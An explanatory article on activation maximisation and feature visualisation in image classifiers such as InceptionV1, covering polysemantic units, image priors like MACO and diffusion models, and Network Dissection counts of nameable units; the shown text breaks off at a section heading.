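# Activation maximisation and visual features that humans have no name for

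## Units, activations and what it means for a feature to have a name

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying neural networks that recognise images. A researcher picks one small part of a trained network, and a computer searches for the picture that makes that part respond most strongly. Much of the research concerns InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. Some of the pictures produced from it show curves, wheels or dogs' heads. Many others show textures and tangles that viewers cannot describe. Christoph Molnar, in the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, writes that many such images contain abstract features "for which we have no words or mental concept". Researchers disagree about why. The pictures may be poor evidence of what the network has learned, the learned features may be muddled, or the network may detect something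 in photographs that people have never had reason to talk about.

### From pixels to activations

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. InceptionV1 takes images 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers. Its output is a list of 1,000 probabilities, one for each category in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs it was trained on. Layers of simple calculating elements, called neurons, compute the probabilities from the image. In the notation of *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), x is the image, θ is the set of numbers that training has fixed, and aᵢˡ(θ, x) is the activation of neuron i in layer l, the single number that neuron outputs for that image.

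A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. In InceptionV1 this function is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Inputs with positive weights therefore raise the activation, and those with negative weights lower it.

Most of the layers are convolutional, which means that each neuron receives numbers from only a small patch of the layer before it, and that the layer applies the same weights at every position. The activation at position (x, y) is

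a(x, y, z) = max(0, b(z) + Σ w(i, j, c, z) · p(x+i, y+j, c))

where p stands for the activations of the previous layer, the sum runs over the positions (i, j) in the patch and over everything the previous layer computed there (c), w stands for the weights and b for a constant. The index z picks out one set of weights. All the neurons that share this set form a channel, and together they output a map that shows where in the picture the channel's pattern occurs. Researchers use the word *unit* for a single neuron or for a whole channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, made most of their pictures for channels. InceptionV1 has more than 5,000 of them in its nine main layers, which run from mixed3a to mixed5b, and a label such as 4e:55 means channel 55 of layer mixed4e.

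A neuron's receptive field is the part of the original image that can affect the neuron. If a neuron takes input from a patch three positions wide, and each position depends on a patch three pixels wide, the neuron's receptive field is five pixels wide, because the pixel patches overlap. Receptive fields grow in this way from layer to layer. Pixels near the edge of the field usually have little influence, so the effective receptive field is smaller than the theoretical one.

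Units in later layers also respond to more complicated patterns. Units in the first layers respond to edges and plain textures, and some units in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced a car-detecting unit in the later layer mixed4c back through its weights. They found that it combines the responses of window units in the upper part of its patch with those of wheel units in the lower part.

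A pattern can be spread over several units. At each position in mixed4e, the 832 channels give 832 activations, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 832-dimensional space. A direction in this activation space is a list of weights, one per unit, and its response to an image is the weighted sum of the units' activations. A single unit is a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. In *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gave a direction whose picture was a black and white mosaic. Directions matter because every neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can detect a pattern spread over thirty units as readily as one confined to a single unit. In this field, a feature is a pattern in the input that some unit or direction responds to.

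### What training asks of a unit

Training starts from random weights. The computer shows the network a labelled photograph, compares the resulting probabilities with the label, and works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process with a very large number of photographs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The label applies only to the final output, so no term in the calculation refers to fur or wheels, and a unit in the middle of the network incurs no penalty for responding to something that has no name.

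The number of channels that match a human concept can change without changing a network's answers. Bau, Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with an experiment that Molnar describes in *Learned Features*. They took the 256 channels of one layer and computed 256 new ones, each a weighted mixture of the originals. This mixing was a rotation of activation space, which destroys no information, so the next layer can reverse it and the network classifies images exactly as well as before. However, fewer of the new channels matched a concept in a large collection of images that people had labelled pixel by pixel.

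The experiment doesn't explain why the original channels matched human concepts more often than random mixtures did, even though the network wasn't trained to make them match. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert noticed the same tendency by eye. Random directions often looked interpretable to them, but less often than units did. ReLU is a plausible cause. Barez and colleagues point out that when such a function acts on each neuron separately, individual neurons differ computationally from arbitrary directions, and a single neuron can then carry a meaningful feature by itself. This is a reason to expect some units to be nameable, but it doesn't guarantee that all of them will be.

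*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) cites less direct evidence from Leavitt and Morcos, who added a term to the training objective that discouraged units from responding selectively to particular classes of image. Discouraging this selectivity could even improve accuracy, while encouraging it reduced accuracy. The result is only suggestive, because a unit can have a name without being selective for a class. A unit that detects curves, for example, may respond to them in photographs of anything. Researchers who do want units to match words have to impose this explicitly. They can, for instance, build a concept bottleneck model, which forces information through a layer of concepts chosen in advance, but this often reduces accuracy.

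### Having a name and lacking one

Whether a feature matches a human concept depends on what concepts are, and philosophers have no agreed account of that. Freiesleben, a philosopher of machine learning, avoids the dispute by looking at what concepts do. A person who has the concept *metro* can tell metros from other things, whether in Munich or in London, and a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen. Freiesleben calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it.

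The definition is broad because it requires only one competent user, so it includes specialist concepts such as *bokeh*, the photographer's word for the look of an out-of-focus background. The set of human concepts also changes over time. Nobody had the concept *smartphone* a century ago, and people who hunted 100,000 years ago probably had many concepts for hunting that nobody now understands. A unit can therefore gain or lose a name without any change to the network.

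Barez and colleagues define a concept more widely, as any distinct and reusable piece of information identifiable across different contexts, whether or not people can describe it. They add that concepts fitting no familiar human category remain underexplored. Olah and colleagues reserve the term "meaningful feature" for one that genuinely responds to a property people can articulate. In a similar sense, a feature is *nameable* if people can describe it in words well enough for others to recognise it, even if the description is clumsy and no dictionary has a word for it.

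Units can lack a name for different reasons. Some seem to respond to several things that each have a name. The best-known example is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used a computer to search for dissimilar pictures that all excite this unit, they got cats, foxes and cars. Three years later, Olah and colleagues listed cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and said explicitly that the unit was not responding to something the animals and cars have in common. They called it polysemantic, the usual term for a unit that responds to several apparently unrelated things.

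Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote that paper and now works at the AI company Goodfire, has since changed his mind. He argues that the unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post...* (2026), a report on the news site Newsroom America. Chris Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford University, told reporters that the post containing this claim amounts to little more than a hunch. If Cammarata is right, the standard example of a mixed unit is an ordinary shape detector that people misread for years. The V shape would then have to account for the furry legs as well as the faces and car fronts, and plain drawings of a V should also excite the unit.

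Other units respond to one coherent pattern that had no name. *Zoom In* and a later article, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), describe a family of fifteen units in mixed3a that respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine detail and the other contains smooth, coarse variation. Photographs that excite them include the tiny head feathers of a hummingbird against a blurred background, the latticework of a microphone, and the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen. Each unit prefers a particular orientation, and together they cover the full circle. The researchers confirmed their reading with artificial images that varied the orientation and the ratio between fine and coarse detail.

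Fine-to-coarse units are easy to confuse with detectors for the edges of objects, and the network does use them mainly to help find such edges. But they also respond to changes in the level of detail where no object ends. Units of this sort stop being nameless once somebody describes them carefully. Before 2020, few people would have listed a change in the level of detail among the things one can see in a photograph. Now researchers in a small community use the phrase "high-low frequency" and understand one another, which makes it a human concept by Freiesleben's definition.

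A unit might also respond consistently to a pattern that people cannot learn to recognise, however many examples they study. The pattern might be too faint to see, or might depend on too many small details to hold in mind. Such units are still hypothetical. A picture that people cannot describe is not enough to show that one exists, because Olah and colleagues report that the high-low frequency units confused them too at first. The claim needs evidence that people tried to learn the pattern, with adequate examples and feedback, and failed. In an intermediate case, people might learn to pick out the right photographs without being able to explain how they do it.

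### What would make an unnamed feature an error

Whether a feature without a name is a mistake by the network depends on the standard used to judge it.

A feature is wrong by the narrowest standard, the task itself, if it does not help the network classify new photographs from the same source as the training set. Large networks can memorise accidental details of individual training pictures, and Freiesleben notes that they can even fit random noise. A unit that responds to such a detail lowers the training error but is useless or harmful on new photographs.

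A feature can pass that test and still fail on images unlike the training data. Freiesleben's example is a network that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. The rule works as long as new photographs come from the same collection, where one animal is usually shown in snow. It fails when the other animal is photographed in snow.

Some features are merely unlike human categories. Freiesleben imagines a network that has to distinguish sweaters from shoes. It might use the overall shape, which defines the two classes, or cues that people also use, such as pleats and shoelaces. It might equally use the fine texture typical of sweaters, which people seldom rely on, perhaps because other cues are easier to see from a distance. The texture predicts sweaters reliably, in the training photographs and in most others, so using it is an error only in the sense that a person would have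 done it differently.

Whether people can name a feature is therefore separate from whether it is a correct cue. Snow is easy to name, but relying on it leads the network to make mistakes about wolves. The network does well using the sweater texture, which is hard to describe. A network can also give a good feature too much weight. Freiesleben objects that a gibbon-like texture on a panda should not outweigh the animal's shape. This objection concerns how the network combines its features and leaves open whether the texture itself is a sound cue.

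The dispute over images that activation maximisation produces but no one can describe involves two questions. The first is whether the unit responds to a mixture of familiar things, to a single pattern that no one has described yet, or to something people could not learn to recognise. The second is whether the feature fails at prediction, inside or outside the training data, or only differs from the features people use.

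Researchers have offered four explanations for why some units produce pictures that people can't read. One is that the pictures are misleading, because the search produces images unlike those the network ordinarily receives, and a unit with an unreadable picture may respond to familiar things in photographs. Another is that a single unit mixes several nameable features, which a tool such as a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions) might separate. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blames faults of training, and above all an architecture that made the later layers of InceptionV1 overflow. Freiesleben, drawing on 2019 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, thinks networks probably also use real, predictive patterns that people have no concept for. Each explanation could be true of some units, so much of the disagreement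 is about how many units each one explains.

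## How activation maximisation draws what a unit responds to

Whether an unreadable picture is evidence about a unit depends on how the computer made it. Activation maximisation poses the task as an optimisation problem. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced it in 2009, and most later versions fit one formula:

x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x is an image and a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less like a real one. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts, and if it is zero, only the activation counts. "Argmax" means that x*, the feature visualisation, is the image that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible.

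### The search step by step

There are too many possible images to try them all, so the computer gradually improves a single image. The network's weights stay fixed.

1. The computer starts with an image of random noise.
2. It passes the image through the network and reads off the unit's activation.
3. It works backwards through the layers to find the gradient. This is a list that gives, for each of the 150,528 numbers in the image, how fast the activation would rise if that number rose slightly. Training uses the same calculation but applies it to the weights.
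4. It moves every number a small distance in the favourable direction. In symbols, the new image is x + ε · ∂a/∂x, where ε is the step size.
5. It applies the constraint, either by also stepping down the gradient of λR(x) or by replacing the image with a slightly more natural version, such as a blurred copy.
6. It returns to step 2, and stops when the activation reaches a chosen level or after a fixed number of rounds. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560.

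Researchers call any constraint that keeps the image close to what real images look like a prior.

A unit with two inputs, a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, is simple enough to follow the loop by hand. The length of x is limited to at most 1 so that the activation cannot grow without limit. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. At the starting point (1, 0), the activation is 3. A step of size 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4), which is rescaled to length 1, giving about (0.96, 0.29) and an activation of about 4.04. Two more rounds raise the activation to 4.56 and then 4.80. The search settles at (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 5. This optimum is a scaled-down copy of the weights (3, 4). Deeper in a network, the gradient changes with the image, and no such template exists.

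A unit that computes max(x₁, 0.9x₂) detects two patterns and responds to whichever is stronger. Under the same limit on length, its highest activation is 1, at (1, 0). The point (0, 1) gives 0.9, almost as much, but the optimum doesn't include the second pattern. Starting the search from a different point can reveal it. At (0.6, 0.8) the second pattern is stronger, so the gradient points only towards it and the search ends at (0, 1). This is less reliable in real networks because searches from different random images often converge on similar results, according to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*.

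### Choosing what to maximise

The researcher chooses a(x). If the target is one neuron at one position, the picture is no larger than the neuron's receptive field. If the target is a channel, a(x) adds up the whole map, so each extra copy of the pattern raises the total. This helps explain why such pictures often repeat a pattern like wallpaper. The same choice exists in a vision transformer, a later type of network that cuts an image into patches and passes information between them. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, treated each of the numbers that a transformer keeps for every patch as a channel and combined its values across the patches.

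DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published at Google in 2015, maximises the sum of the squared activations in a whole layer. The derivative of a² is 2a, so the units that already respond most have the largest influence on the next step. When the search starts from a photograph, faint resemblances grow stronger with each step, so a cloud that looks slightly like an animal can turn into one. The resulting image shows what the layer amplifies as a whole, but it does not separate the effects of individual units.

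In the output layer, activation maximisation can target either a class's score or its probability. The network computes the probabilities from the scores with the softmax function, which divides e to the power of one class's score by the sum of the same expression over all classes. If two classes have scores of 10 and 8, the first has a probability of about 0.88. If the scores change to 5 and −5, its probability rises above 0.9999 although its own score has halved. Zhu and Cangelosi therefore maximised the scores, since a search can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also got better-looking pictures from the scores, though they acknowledged that softmax may simply be harder to optimise.

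Maximising a class's probability instead of its score can also be useful. An image that maximises the score for hartebeest, an African antelope, is likely to excite the unit for impala as well, possibly more strongly. The probability falls when other classes score highly, so maximising it favours features peculiar to the hartebeest. In their survey, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune recommend this kind of selectivity for any layer, because an image that excites twenty units equally shows little about any one of them.

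The target can also be a direction instead of a unit, and the choice can make a large difference. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, drew pictures of the six neurons that contributed most to a classifier's prediction and checked whether each picture preserved the features behind that prediction. For a vision transformer, the pictures scored 0.11 on top-1 accuracy. When the researchers used six features of a sparse autoencoder instead, the score rose to 0.99. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the autoencoder lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.83. A poor picture of a transformer's neuron may therefore be due to a badly chosen target, but this explanation is less likely for convolutional networks.

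### Why the search produces noise

With no prior, the search usually ends in fine-grained noise. The survey shows an image made for the bell pepper class of CaffeNet, a version of a well-known classifier from 2012. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but people see only speckle. If the search starts from a photograph instead of noise, it can end in an adversarial example, which looks unchanged to people but which the network misclassifies. Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated this in 2013 with a photograph of a school bus that a network labelled an ostrich.

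The basic method tends to produce grain instead of objects, partly because an image has so many pixels. Suppose that changing any one of the image's 150,528 numbers by a barely visible amount raises the activation by only 0.00001. Changing all of them in the favourable direction would still raise it by about 1.5. That direction can differ from one pixel to the next, so the combined change looks like grain. An object appears only if thousands of neighbouring pixels change together, and the basic update rule doesn't coordinate them.

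The network's layout also adds a checkerboard pattern. Many convolutional layers skip positions as they move across the image, and pooling layers summarise a small patch in one number. When the gradient travels back through these layers, some pixels receive more of it than their neighbours do. *Feature Visualization* presents this as an important cause but not a full explanation.

Some of the noise may also be informative. Zhu and Cangelosi point to earlier work in which networks classified new images well using fine detail that people could not recognise. If the unit relies on such detail, a prior that removes all the noise also removes part of what the unit detects.

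### Penalties, shifts and waves

The early remedies for noise acted on the pixels. In 2013 Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman penalised extreme pixel values. In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has 1, so the penalty favours smooth areas over speckle. Other researchers blurred the image slightly in every round. All these methods weaken real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but leaves strong edges alone, reduces the damage.

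Before each step, the computer randomly shifts and rotates the image slightly, and it keeps only the improvements that survive these movements on average. This suppresses noise, because a checkerboard that excites a unit only when it lines up exactly with the pixel grid loses its effect when it moves by one pixel, while a shifted eye still excites a unit that responds to eyes. *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

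In the same article, the researchers changed what the search adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, and a Fourier transform finds how much of each wave it contains. Slow waves carry the broad shapes and fast waves the fine detail. The computer adjusts one number z for each wave instead of adjusting pixels, multiplies it by a fixed weight w that is larger for slow waves, and converts the result back into an image. If one wave has half the weight of another, plain gradient ascent changes it only a quarter as much for the same slope, because the weight scales both the gradient for z and the resulting change in the wave. Broad shapes therefore develop before fine detail. The researchers also separated the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs.

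Describing the image in waves instead of pixels does not change which image has the highest activation. But the search rarely reaches that image, and the change can lead it to a different local peak. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether their method only sped up the search or also acted as a prior. It still reduced the fine noise with every other constraint switched off.

The method worked on InceptionV1 but failed on deeper networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, made pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer and averaged their spectra. The pictures had far more energy in the fast waves than photographs do, a discrepancy the researchers did not see in older networks. Their remedy, MACO, rests on the fact that each wave has a magnitude, which is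 its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its peaks fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the computer adjust only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), with r fixed and φ free

F⁻¹ converts the waves back to pixels. Fine noise cannot dominate the image, because the fast waves are never stronger than they are in an average photograph. The method needs only two random disturbances, cropping and a little added noise, and it ran for 256 steps.

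Fel and colleagues compared methods by showing the pictures to six other classifiers. For pictures made from a network called ResNetV2, each classifier assigned between 82 and 97 per cent of the newer method's pictures to the intended class, against 20 to 64 per cent for the older Fourier method. So the newer method's pictures contained cues that other networks share. This test covered only class scores, and a unit in a middle layer has no label to check the pictures against.

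### Generators and diffusion models as priors

None of these priors includes information about objects. Pictures for the bell pepper class, for example, often show scattered pieces of shiny green skin and no complete pepper. The network may have learned only the skin, or adding another patch of skin may have been easier for the search than forming a whole pepper. We can't tell which from the picture.

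In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues produced the images with a generator, a second network trained to turn a code of 4,096 numbers into an image that resembles an ImageNet photograph. The computer searches for the code h that maximises a(G(h)), where G(h) is the generator's image and a is the unit's activation. A small change to the code alters many pixels in a coordinated way, so the search produces whole objects with natural colours. However, the pictures varied little and looked much like the nine photographs that activated each unit most. A later version added a little random noise at each step to keep the search from settling on one picture. The other two parts of each step move the search towards higher activation and towards a more realistic image.

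The generator made its pictures more realistic but harder to interpret, because nobody can separate its contribution from that of the network under study. Fel and colleagues avoided generators for this reason. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) raise the same objection in *VITAL* and use photographs to make their images realistic instead. For each unit, they collect the photograph patches that excite it most, record how the activations in earlier layers are distributed for these patches, and adjust a new image until its own activations have a similar distribution. To compare two distributions, VITAL sorts both lists of activations and penalises the difference between entries of equal rank. If a channel responds strongly at five positions in a typical photograph, an image that excites it at fifty positions incurs a large penalty, which discourages the wallpaper effect. VITAL also weights each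 activation by its contribution to the target unit, so that the grass behind a bird doesn't appear in the picture for a beak detector.

ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 per cent of VITAL's class pictures to the intended class, but only 29.4 per cent of MACO's. MACO's score is hard to reconcile with the results Fel and colleagues reported. Fel and colleagues used a different ResNet and made pictures 512 pixels wide, while Görgün and colleagues made MACO's at 224, so the ranking may depend partly on settings. VITAL also has a drawback, because its images have to match the activations of chosen photographs and so can hardly reveal a pattern that those photographs lack.

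Recent methods mostly use diffusion models, networks trained to produce a plausible image by removing noise in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes the diffusion model Stable Diffusion draw an image that excites the chosen neurons. The search covers only what prompts can express, so it suits features that have names better than features that don't. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Zhou, Luo and colleagues tried *DEXTER* on a sparse-autoencoder feature of the vision model DINOv3 that seems to respond to wing-like shapes. The best image from *DEXTER* reached an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15.

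Zhou and colleagues' own method, EnergyDPS, uses no text. It runs an ordinary diffusion model, and at every step it predicts the finished image, calculates how to change it to raise the feature's activation, and nudges the half-finished image that way. On 100 features, four human raters gave the results an average of 2.92 out of 4 for the clarity of the shared concept, against 1.92 for MACO. These ratings measure how clear a picture looks, so a highly rated picture may still be wrong about what the feature responds to.

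Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, avoid a separate search for each image. They represent images as codes from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and train a small autoencoder to gather the codes of images that strongly activate the unit around one centre. To draw a picture, they move the code of an existing image towards that centre and pass the result to Stable Diffusion. For a unit that responded most to photographs of green plants and insects, the method drew similar scenes. It also raised the activation of a unit in a vision transformer, but even with photographic images, what that unit detected remained ambiguous.

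Researchers have also applied activation maximisation to diffusion models themselves. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes a search for the compressed image code that most strongly activates a feature inside such a model. The search starts from an image that the model generated under the influence of the same feature. This provides a recognisable starting point but biases the result towards that image.

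### Units with several preferred patterns

Even with a realistic prior, the best image for a unit that computes max(x₁, 0.9x₂) shows only one of its two patterns. Researchers call a unit with several preferred patterns multifaceted. The patterns may be related, like the human and lion faces that activate a face detector the survey describes, or they may have no evident connection.

One remedy uses photographs to choose the starting points. In 2016, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune clustered training images, averaged the images in each cluster and began one search from each average. Each search then tends to reach the nearest local maximum of the unit's activation.

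*Feature Visualization* instead makes several pictures at once and penalises them for being alike. It compares them by measuring how strongly each pair of channels responds together at the same positions. This measure comes from research on artistic style and is more sensitive to texture than to layout. For unit 143 of layer mixed4a, a single search drew something like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. The varied set included pictures without eyes, so the researchers concluded that the unit responds mainly to fur texture. Unit 9 of mixed5a responded to several kinds of ball.

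The penalty can also create spurious differences. Suppose a computer searches for two images that maximise the total activation of the max(x₁, 0.9x₂) unit minus 0.2 times their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two copies of (1, 0) score 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.8. The pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the second pattern appears, as intended. But the best pair scores about 1.94 and lies beyond both patterns, at roughly (0.98, −0.18) and (−0.21, 0.98), because moving the images further apart lowers the penalty more than it lowers the activation. Something similar happened in real pictures, where unrelated details such as eyes appeared. A varied set that looks like a jumble is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to a jumble of features.

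Sampling offers another way to find several patterns. Zhou and colleagues argue that researchers should draw many images from a distribution instead of looking for one optimum. The distribution they propose is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(βs(x))

where p(x) is how common an image is among natural ones, s(x) is the activation and β sets the strength of the preference for high activation. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, by a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose that images of the two patterns are equally common and give activations of 1 and 0.9. With β = 5, about 62 per cent of the samples show the first pattern and 38 per cent the second. With β = 50 the second falls below 1 per cent, and the method behaves much like ordinary maximisation.

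For one feature of DINOv3, samples at moderate activations showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. At high activations, all the samples contained a tennis ball, in varied surroundings. A picture of the maximum alone would have suggested the name "tennis ball", which fits only the feature's strongest responses.

### What the prior adds to the picture

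The methods range from using no prior, which gives a picture that depends only on the network but looks like noise, to using a strong prior, which gives recognisable scenes, some of whose contents may come from the prior. No setting removes both problems, since even a simple penalty amounts to an assumption about which images are likely. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) is the same as maximising e^(a(x)) · e^(−λR(x)), in which the second factor acts as a probability for each image. A total variation penalty, for example, treats smooth images as more likely, so it will smooth the picture even when the unit detects a rough texture such as gravel.

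Making the images more realistic can greatly reduce activation. When Fel and colleagues removed the random cropping and added noise from MACO, the class score of the pictures rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but their Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of pictures lies from real photographs, worsened from 208 to 325. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images for a model that predicts brain activity. Their face-like images raised the predicted response of a face-selective area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. They regard such images as exaggerated stimuli, not typical examples of what the area responds to.

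Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct test of what outside guidance can add. They held a feature's activation roughly constant, between about 16 and 18, while increasing the influence of a text prompt that described a great white shark. The pictures changed markedly to match the prompt. High activation therefore does not show that the feature has anything to do with the most conspicuous object in the picture. The researchers knew which prompt they had added, but a diffusion model's built-in biases are much harder to list.

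They also replaced the diffusion model trained on ImageNet with one trained only on faces. One automatic score for visual quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another barely changed, from 6.78 to 6.74. Neither score measures whether a well-drawn face is relevant. The researchers acknowledge that explanations depend on the prior, and that a natural-image prior may miss evidence that the model uses but photographs seldom contain. Fel and colleagues concede a similar limitation of MACO, because an informative picture may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images.

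The way researchers developed these methods introduced a less visible bias. An essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems observes that they kept changes to the procedure that made the pictures easier to understand. That is reasonable for exploration, but the resulting pictures cannot test whether networks learn intelligible features, because researchers chose the procedure for making pictures intelligible. The essay compares this with adjusting a statistical analysis until the result is significant. The argument counts against treating readable pictures as proof, but it has less force against the unreadable ones, which stayed unreadable despite years of effort to make them clear.

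If the same pattern appears under several priors, such as MACO, a diffusion model and a simple penalty, it probably didn't come from any one of them. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the pictures of one DINOv3 neuron varied drastically with the method and often collapsed into texture, so someone who saw only one picture might have confidently named the neuron.

### Photographs instead of synthetic images

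The simplest alternative to synthesising an image is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, usually nine. These photographs contain no optimisation artefacts, and researchers can also inspect photographs that produce medium or low activations.

A photograph that activates a unit often doesn't show which part of the scene matters. If a unit responds to a bird on a branch, it may detect the bird, the branch or the blurred leaves behind them. Researchers can narrow this down by locating the peak in the channel's map and cropping the photograph to the unit's receptive field, but in later layers that field may cover most of the image. Even a small crop contains colour, texture and shape together. Activation maximisation can separate them, because the image it produces need not include a branch that doesn't raise the activation.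 A strong learned prior reduces this advantage, because a generator trained on photographs of birds, many of them on branches, may add a branch whether or not it raises the activation.

A collection of photographs may also lack the combination a unit responds to most. If the unit responds to several patterns, the top nine photographs may all show the same one. In the max(x₁, 0.9x₂) example, nine good photographs of the first pattern would be enough to hide the second. Searching is also slower. Zhou and colleagues needed 4,252 seconds to scan ImageNet for one feature, against 48 seconds to make a picture with MACO and 96 with their own method. This comparison exaggerates the disadvantage of photographs, though, because a single scan can record the activations of every unit.

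Synthetic pictures and photographs are most useful together. After the varied pictures of unit 143 suggested that it responds to fur, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert looked through the photographs that activated it. Most fitted that description, but one showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. This is evidence that the unit detects texture rather than the dog's head shown in the first synthetic picture.

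## How many units people can recognise and describe

Several groups have tried to count how many of a network's units people can make sense of. Their results differ widely, partly because they measured different abilities. Some tested whether people could recognise a unit's pattern in new photographs, and others tested whether people or computers could describe it in words.

### Matching units to a list of labels

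In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared units with regions that people had outlined in photographs. They merged five existing collections into one called Broden, which has 1,197 labels for objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Each label corresponds to an English word.

1. They ran all the images through the network and found the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions.
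2. They enlarged the unit's map for each image to the size of the image and marked the region above that level.
3. They compared the marked regions with the regions belonging to each label in turn.

The comparison gives a fraction called intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of the two)

Both counts covered all images with labels of the relevant kind. If the fraction exceeded 0.04, the researchers classified the unit as a detector for that label. If several labels passed, they kept the one with the highest fraction.

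A threshold of 4 per cent is lenient. If the unit's regions and the labelled regions each contain 1,000 pixels, 77 shared pixels are enough, because 77/1,923 is just over 0.04. But the test can be impossible to pass for very common labels, because a unit's marked regions cover only about 0.5 per cent of all pixels. A unit that responded only to grey would fail if grey covered more than an eighth of the collection. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of the networks stable, so the ranking is more informative than the number.

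Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) report that order in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study. They counted the different concepts that had at least one detector in each network's last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Layers differ in size, though, and VGG had the highest ratio of concepts to units. Neither the count nor the ratio is the share of units that pass the test, since twenty dog detectors count as one concept.

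The number of detectors also depended on training. Networks trained to recognise places had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Tripling the last layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units produced more detectors, but a further increase to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet had reached its capacity to separate concepts, or that more concepts would not have helped with the task. The list of only 1,197 labels may also have limited the count.

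To check the automatic labels, the researchers used descriptions written by people. Three raters had looked at the image patches that most excited each unit of an AlexNet trained on places and written a short phrase for it. The unit counted as interpretable if other raters agreed that the phrase was valid. For these units, raters also looked at fifteen images with highlighted patches and judged whether the automatic label described most of them.

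| Layer of AlexNet | Units | Units with a valid human description | Share | Automatic labels accepted for those units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 59% | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 49% | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 64% | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 67% | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 76% | 71% |

People could describe 882 of the 1,376 units, or 64 per cent. This is the closest thing in the literature to a direct count of nameable units, but it covers only one small network and the patches that excited each unit most. A description only had to fit most of those patches, so a unit that responded to lamps in nine patches and to something unrelated in six could still pass.

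The last column shows why failing the automatic test is weak evidence that a unit has no name. In the first layer, people found a valid description for 57 units, but raters accepted the automatic label for only about 21 of them. Broden contains few labels for the simple patterns that units in early layers detect, and Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores badly if its concept is missing from the list. The units that respond to a change from fine to coarse detail would probably have failed in 2017, since nobody described them until 2020. The two descriptions could also differ when both were reasonable. For example, people described one unit as detecting horizontal lines, but its automatic label was "crosswalk".

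A unit that passes the test may still respond to more than one kind of thing. One of GoogLeNet's best-matching units responded to jets and other white ellipsoids, and another responded to both horses and dogs.

### Choosing between two photographs

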